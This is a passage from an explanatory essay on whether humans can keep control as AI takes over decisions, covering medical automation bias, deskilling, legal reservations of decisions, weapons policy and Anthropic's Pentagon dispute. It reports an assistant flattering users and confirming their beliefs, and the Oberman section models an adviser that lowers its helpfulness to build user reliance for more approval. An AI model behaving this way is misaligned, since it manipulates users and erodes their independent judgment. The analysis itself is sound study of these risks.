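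Whether doctors kept a right answer when the AI gave a wrong one depended a lot on the AI's citations. When they thought no citation supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. Trusting a well-supported answer was usually sensible, since the AI was right on 93 per cent of questions where most of the doctors saw support and 66 per cent of the others. But it left the doctors with little protection when the AI cited a plausible source for a wrong answer.

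People can also trust AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

### Are two judges better than one?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, humans with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI.

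The result depended heavily on whether humans or the AI did better alone. When humans were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a human lowered performance by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment with different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with AI 69 per cent. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people reached 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

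If so, human decision-makers will make results worse in more and more tasks as AI improves, as human partners eventually did in computer chess. Most of the early experiments used older kinds of AI, but the same researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and finds the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. AI agents found and read the papers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

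Trials with doctors mostly fit this pattern. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, and randomly chose who could consult GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors therefore gained little from access to a more accurate model.

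A second trial had a better result. Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients in five written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case. They did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

Less experienced people can gain far more from AI advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Those who could use a language model listed the right diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those who could not. In one case, 85 per cent of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of those without it did. But a student who could not have reached a diagnosis alone has little basis for rejecting a wrong one from the model.

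All these experiments score people against a known right answer. Independent human judgment matters for control even where employers would get more accurate answers by leaving people out. Somebody has to notice when the AI starts to fail or pursues the wrong aim, and people who have adopted its answers as their own are badly placed to do so.

### Finding polyps without the AI

Doctors who use AI may also get worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 but used it only on certain days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies that doctors there did without AI before and after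 the system was introduced.

The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The number of *advanced* adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the growths they missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones.

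The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not assign patients to the two periods at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the season or the mix of patients could explain the difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

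A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
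|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better after using AI than before, so it seems to have helped them only while they used it. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase, which is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill. It also left out the smallest growths, which inattentive doctors might miss first. The AI hardly helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. Together, the two studies don't settle whether experienced doctors lose skill within months.

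### Asking an assistant how to live

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. They give the example of someone who has GPS and so isn't disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

They define disempowerment in the same terms. A conversation with an AI assistant disempowers a user to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature. Or it might write her a public comment that doesn't express her position.

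Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, applied this definition to 1.5 million user conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. A transcript rarely shows a user's deeper values, so the ratings mostly measure the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, the potential was rated severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion or the user handed it decisions in many areas of life.

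Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. People therefore seem to defer most on the questions that should depend most on their own values.

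The assistant seldom invented falsehoods. More often, it agreed too eagerly with what users already believed, or confidently judged a partner from the user's account alone. Many users asked for this, and some sent the messages it wrote for them unchanged. One group of users regretted sending such messages to partners or relatives, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". There were signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

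In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs of distorted judgments or actions, and those signs often included regret. User ratings can therefore help detect advice that people regret, but not advice that misleads them without their noticing.

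The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because the people who leave ratings may have changed. They also didn't track individual users across conversations, so their data can't show whether people grow more dependent over time.

### An adviser that gains from being trusted

Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explore how dependence on AI advice could grow. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and couldn't find the route alone, although she still wants to go to the same places.

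Let ε be the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. After each message, it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η measures how strongly a message builds it. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, for which η is zero, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, perhaps through flattery. The less helpful answer earns less approval now, but the more a user relies on the adviser, the more highly they will rate all its later messages.

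In Oberman's numerical example, a reliance-building message loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval. If the user starts with no reliance, the message raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and approval is worth 5 per cent less with each round of delay. For a message sent at the start of a 15-round session, the later gains are worth about 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round session they are worth about 0.102. An adviser that maximises approval will therefore build reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

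One such message does little harm, but an adviser can send many over a long relationship. With no limit on the relationship's length, the adviser in this example builds reliance for 64 rounds and then stops, because the remaining gains are too small to justify continuing. By then the user follows its advice 47 per cent of the time. Oberman supposes that she values a hard task and that the advice steers her towards an easy alternative. She would do the hard task every time without the advice, but now she does it only 53 per cent of the time, though her values haven't changed.

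A test at launch can miss this for two reasons. It might measure how much one message can change what a user does, but that is limited by how much she already relies on the adviser, which is very little at first. Each message looks harmless while ε gradually rises. The test might also use short sessions, in which building reliance does not increase the adviser's reward. The same system with the same reward could then behave differently once it has a long memory.

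Oberman considers two safeguards that work in his model. An outside limit on ε bounds how much control the user can lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to make the user rely on it. Neither undoes the effects of advice the user has already followed. It is also hard to see how anyone could enforce a limit on a person's trust, although a hospital could switch off its AI for some cases.

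The model shows what an adviser might do in the worst case, not what existing assistants do. It assumes that people give higher ratings to an adviser they rely on. This is plausible, but Sharma and colleagues' data don't directly test it. The model also leaves out the loss of skill, which would make matters worse, and the possibility that people use advice to form a better plan of their own.

### When people improve on the advice

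Doctors sometimes do form such plans. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care doctors up to six difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A panel of experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand. In the records of 6,928 earlier patients, the AI's advice had looked better than doctors' decisions overall, but not in the complex cases.

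Without AI, the doctors chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. Those who saw the AI's single recommendation did so 56.3 per cent of the time. This improvement may be due to chance, but the doctors clearly did much better than if they had always followed the advice, which was optimal only 31.8 per cent of the time. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, for example with somewhat more or less fluid, and these choices were optimal far more often than treatments further from it. One doctor wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

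But doctors who saw a recommendation chose that exact treatment in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 8.0 per cent for unaided doctors. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good advice.

In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, doctors who saw two or three options to consider did about as well as unaided doctors, and those who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose an optimal one only 42.9 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected this less directive advice to protect doctors' judgment. Some doctors complained that conflicting options were frustrating, and a clear recommendation may have been easier to challenge.

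These results match the earlier finding that people add most when they are better at the task than the machine. How people and AI divide the work may matter too. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update found better results when each handled different parts of a task, although this comparison can't prove that the division caused the difference. Written cases probably also understate what doctors contribute, because they give the doctor and the AI the same information. At the bedside, a doctor can examine the patient and ask what she is afraid of, while the AI may learn only what the doctor types in.

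People may also learn from AI while they are still in training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting benefit.

### What training, rotation and first opinions preserve

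Asking people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's does not fully protect their judgment. The dermatologists wrote theirs down first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists who diagnosed patients before seeing the AI's suggestions corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their mistakes, but sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Doctors did better with AI than without it in both arrangements, but doctors and AI together did not clearly do better than the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

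A first opinion therefore records an independent judgment, but it doesn't keep the final decision independent. The record is still valuable if someone else uses it. The dermatologists and the AI initially disagreed in roughly a third of the decisions. A clinic could send such cases to another doctor before either answer influenced the other, though this would still miss mistakes that the first doctor and the AI both made. The clinic would also learn how often its doctors are right when the AI is wrong, which it can't find out from final decisions alone.

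The evidence for rotating between work with and without AI is weaker. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The Polish centres did something similar by alternating days with and without AI, but their doctors' unaided detection rate still fell. The alternation may have prevented a larger drop, but this can't be tested because no group there used AI every day. It also made the drop measurable, because a centre that always used AI would have had no unaided examinations to compare.

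Training can preserve particular skills if people keep practising them. Bainbridge recommended simulators for operators who can't practise on the real plant, and training in general strategies for faults that no simulator covers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests, in its review of earlier trials, that teaching people about AI may help them use its advice. Working without AI is a different skill, and none of those trials measured whether such training preserves it.

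Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise on the job. Such training, like the bank's two-year trial of a new model, may happen only if a regulator requires it of every firm.

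## Can the law reserve decisions for humans?

A regulator that can require training can also require that a human do the work or make the decision. Such a rule is called a legal reservation. Unlike technical limits and employers' need for workers, it doesn't automatically weaken as machines improve. It also binds every firm in a market, so a firm that keeps people in charge doesn't lose customers to one that doesn't.

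Some laws that reserve decisions for humans require a human to do the job, while others require a human only to approve what a machine proposes. The weakest let the machine decide but allow the person affected to demand that a human review the case.

### Therapy in Illinois

In August 2025, Illinois reserved a whole job for humans. The state's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

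The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Its definition of therapeutic communication includes offering empathy to someone in distress, but only in a clinical or professional setting. The Act therefore protects the profession better than it reserves the activity for humans, because a woman in Chicago can probably still tell a general-purpose chatbot about her depression every evening, as long as nobody markets it as therapy.

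That may be partly deliberate. *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025) quotes the state's announcement, which lists protecting therapists' jobs among the law's aims, alongside protecting patients. A rule can protect jobs even if people take most of their problems to software.

### Insurers' refusals and high-risk AI

California requires human approval for some decisions by health insurers. UnitedHealthcare and other insurers had faced lawsuits and press scrutiny for using AI to deny claims, according to the Mountain View Voice. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The law took effect on 1 January 2025. The professional must decide each patient's case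 individually, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024).

Under SB 1120, only doctors can refuse or change treatment, but an insurer can still let software approve it. Doctors therefore have fewer cases to read, and the ones they do read are those where the patient has most to lose.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers far more activities but requires less. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Nobody has to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities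 are exempt from this rule if the law considers it disproportionate.

Article 14 also requires makers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is hard to inspect and may not be enough to resist the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses human oversight as its main example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address.

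No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). For AI covered by product-safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

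### The right to ask for a person

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

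The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could pay someone to click "approve" all day. Two courts narrowed this loophole in 2023. In April an appeal court in Amsterdam heard the case of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the judges found no proof that the review was much more than symbolic. In December the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court held that the agency itself makes an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By similar reasoning, Article 22 probably still applies to a bank whose loan officer signs whatever the model recommends.

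Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but it may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour. The digital-rights network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change. The Council settled its position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks could not start until Parliament had settled its own.

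Britain has already replaced Article 22. Its new rules permit most automated decisions if the company provides safeguards such as human review on request. On paper, they also settle whether a decision is still solely automated when an employee merely clicks to approve it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*.

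### Judges

Court authorities in very different political systems have reserved judicial decisions for humans. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court directed that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes. In July 2025, Kerala's High Court in India told its district judges not to use AI to reach findings or write judgments. Guidance for judges in England and Wales lets them use AI for tasks such as summarising documents but holds them personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. The EU's AI Act classifies AI that helps judges interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble states that a human must make the final decision.

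These rules determine who signs a judgment, but they can't guarantee that the judge did the thinking. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told a senator that their staff had used AI in drafting the rulings, which were issued before the usual checks. An intern had used ChatGPT in one court, and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other.

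Lawyers in the two cases noticed the mistakes, and courts have an advantage over most other institutions in catching such errors. A judge must publish reasons, and at least one side has a motive to check them for mistakes and can appeal. A judge who relies on an AI summary may still overlook an argument the summary left out, but the party who made it will probably complain. These protections are weaker when someone has no lawyer.

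A law that reserves decisions for human judges also covers only disputes that reach a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. A human arbitrator reviews each award before it becomes final. The association chose to require this review, but firms that wanted a cheaper procedure could agree to one without it, at least where courts would enforce the result.

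### Weapons and nuclear launch

American policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human to approve each attack. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgment is enough. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Humans can therefore exercise judgment in advance, through design, testing and orders, which is the kind of distant control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defended in principle.

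Talks on an international rule for autonomous weapons stalled in November 2026. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

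On 21 November, a UN arms conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

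The United States and China, the two largest military powers, have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use them, according to the White House. The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. It also covers only the final decision. AI could still interpret the radar and satellite data, rank the options and advise a president who has a few minutes to choose.

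An incident in 1983 shows why the earlier steps matter. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov doubted it because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and because ground radar had detected nothing. If the system had combined all the evidence into one high-confidence assessment, he would have had less reason to doubt it.

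A country also gives up relatively little by keeping a human in charge of nuclear launch. A state with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it gains little from a machine that decides in seconds. In a battle between drone swarms, the side that waits for human approval may lose. That difference probably explains the two diplomatic outcomes better than any difference in how much governments value human judgment.

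### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to reserve decisions for humans through its contracts. Anthropic sold its model Claude to the American military on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording.

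The company's chief executive refused. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. But he argued that current AI was too unreliable to power them. He added that AI could assemble legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up.

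The Pentagon had publicly denied intending to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Neither side, then, was openly proposing to let machines choose targets, but they disagreed about how to define the two uses and whether a supplier could forbid them.

In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and his department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in *US appeals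 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it stops working as the government needs. The majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions for ever. They also rejected the claim of retaliation, because they believed the Pentagon had acted on the fact that Anthropic had refused a contract term.

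Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands for now.

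The majority was reasonably concerned that a supplier able to retrain the model has some authority over what an army can do, though nobody elected it. But the demand for "any lawful use" works as a safeguard only if the law contains the limits. American policy on autonomous weapons rests largely on a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change on its own. A limit that the military can lift alone is weaker than one that only Congress can lift, and a supplier's limit is weaker still if the military can switch suppliers.

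### Do the reviewers change anything?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concludes that most of them rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which they can't do reliably. He thinks such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it. When the system fails, that person gets the blame instead of those who chose to buy it.

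A required approval can become a formality, as it did at the health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that a Cigna program compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures the company would pay for with a given diagnosis. The program sent mismatches to a company doctor, who could refuse them in batches without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

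At that rate, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna replied that the program was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI and helped pay doctors faster. It also said the program didn't deny anyone care because the patients had already been treated, but those patients could still be billed.

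Requiring a doctor to sign each refusal would not have stopped this, because doctors did sign. SB 1120's requirement of an individual determination might have stopped it. But a signature doesn't show whether the doctor considered the case, so a regulator could enforce that requirement only by checking how long doctors took and which files they opened.

Human review works better in some other settings. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-protection hotline see a computer-generated score for the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody told the staff which ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

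Appeals by American patients also change many decisions. The health-policy organisation KFF examined requests for advance approval of treatment in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the public insurance scheme for older people. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of refusals, and insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. So of every 1,000 refusals, about 96 were reversed and 883 went unchallenged. Many of these decisions didn't involve AI, and people probably appeal the refusals that look most mistaken. Still, the figures suggest that a right to review mostly helps the people who use it. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal its program's refusals, according to ProPublica.

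The hotline staff had heard the caller, and people reviewing an appeal usually have a letter from the patient's doctor, so both had information that the first decision had not taken into account. A Cigna doctor who saw only a list of mismatched codes had no other information to check the program's result against and no time to look for any. A law that reserves a decision for a human is therefore more likely to work if it also guarantees that person separate information and enough time to use it. Regulators could require companies to publish how often reviewers overturn the machine's decisions and how many deliberately planted mistakes the reviewers catch.

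Green proposes going further, by requiring an agency that wants to use an algorithm to first justify using one at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or its representatives would then decide whether the agency could go ahead. This would shift the burden of proof to the institution from the employee overseeing the algorithm, where most existing policies put it.

### Utah lets a machine renew prescriptions

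While Illinois was keeping AI out of therapy, Utah removed the need for a human to approve some prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The trial runs under a programme that lets Utah's AI office relax particular rules for a limited time. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers with a potential for abuse, drugs for attention disorders and injections. The system asks the patient questions, then either renews the prescription for $4 or refers the case to a doctor.

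Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the pharmacy receives them. After that, the system renews prescriptions alone. If the doctors found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In 100,000 renewals, that would be about 1,200 serious errors. The test can therefore rule out a bad system but can't show that a system is very safe, which makes it important whether doctors keep checking a sample afterwards.

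Doctronic also reported that its AI chose the same treatment as doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but the figure comes from the company and concerns a different task. It also doesn't show whether the AI or the doctors were right in the four cases where they differed.

The trial keeps people in control of policy. Officials chose the drugs, set the number of checks and can end the arrangement. But they gave up human control over each renewal in exchange for lower cost and quicker access. This may well be a good exchange for a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for ten years, since a doctor who approves such renewals between appointments may not give them much thought.

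### Pressure on the rules

The concern that motivated Utah will arise with every decision reserved for humans. If human approval delays a prescription renewal, some patients run out of medicine and become ill because of a rule meant to protect them. As machines improve, patients lose more by waiting for a person.

Human review can also directly make decisions worse. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those mistakes but also wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions. That leaves 100 of the original mistakes and adds 196 new ones, for a total of 296, almost 50 per cent more than the machine made alone.

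In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large American city, where judges could override an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better, so some people can add a great deal, but a law that reserves decisions for "a judge" can't single those people out.

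California's insurance rule limits this danger because its reviewers see only refusals. If a doctor wrongly overturns one, the insurer usually pays for care the patient didn't need, but nobody goes without needed care. Lawmakers can't always limit the harm this way when they reserve a decision for humans. Wrongly releasing a defendant may harm a future victim, and wrongly detaining him takes away his freedom.

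Competition between jurisdictions adds to the pressure. If Utah's patients do well, voters and companies in other states will ask why they still have to pay for an appointment. Medical licensing slows this competition, since a state can ban a service within its borders. In war, however, a country that reserves targeting decisions for humans can't make its enemies do the same. Laws that reserve decisions for humans are therefore likely to last longest where a country can enforce them alone and where being slower doesn't leave it vulnerable to a rival.

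### Why keep a human who decides no better?

The most common reason given for reserving decisions for humans is accountability. Unlike a model, a person can testify under oath, lose a licence or go to prison. But naming someone as responsible doesn't make it fair to blame them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who is blamed for a machine's failure without having had the power to prevent it. A doctor who has 1.2 seconds to review each insurance claim is close to being one. Accountability justifies reserving a decision for a human only if that human has real authority over it. Otherwise, it would be fairer to hold the company liable.

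The argument from legitimacy concerns whether people accept decisions that go against them. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler drew on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents and found that their respect for legal authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, including whether they had been able to state their case. A court that lost this respect would have to rely more on force. Many Americans find it repugnant for AI to replace a judge, so switching to machine judges could make people less willing to obey the law even if the rulings were more accurate. But people may get used to machine judges, as they have to machines in other areas, and a chatbot could give everyone far more time to state their case than a busy judge can.

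AI's accuracy and public acceptance of it could both change, so some scholars defend a right to be judged by a person on other grounds. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. Unlike a machine, a judge who sends someone to prison lives under the same criminal law and could one day be a defendant. On this view, machine sentencing would be wrong even if it made fewer mistakes, because citizens would no longer be governing one another as equals.

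In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the usual arguments for such a right and finds that none supports it in general. He argues that human judges are also opaque, biased and hard to correct. He suggests that people would be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would let them demand evidence that the system is accurate and fair.

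Huq seems right about most administrative decisions. A patient who wants her tablets cares much more about getting the right dose on time than about whether the person approving them could one day need the same prescription. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are more persuasive about punishment, where the state deliberately harms someone in the name of all its citizens. There are far fewer criminal sentences than insurance claims or prescriptions, so a society could give each one to a judge with time to read the file, even after machines had become better at predicting who will reoffend.

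## Can humans keep control as owners and voters once their work is not needed?

A law that reserves criminal sentencing for human judges lasts only as long as the people who can repeal it want to keep it. In a democracy, those people answer to voters and also listen to the owners of large companies. Owners and voters don't need jobs to keep their rights. If ownership and votes still give people power after machines take over most work, people could keep setting society's aims without doing the work themselves.

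### Owning without working

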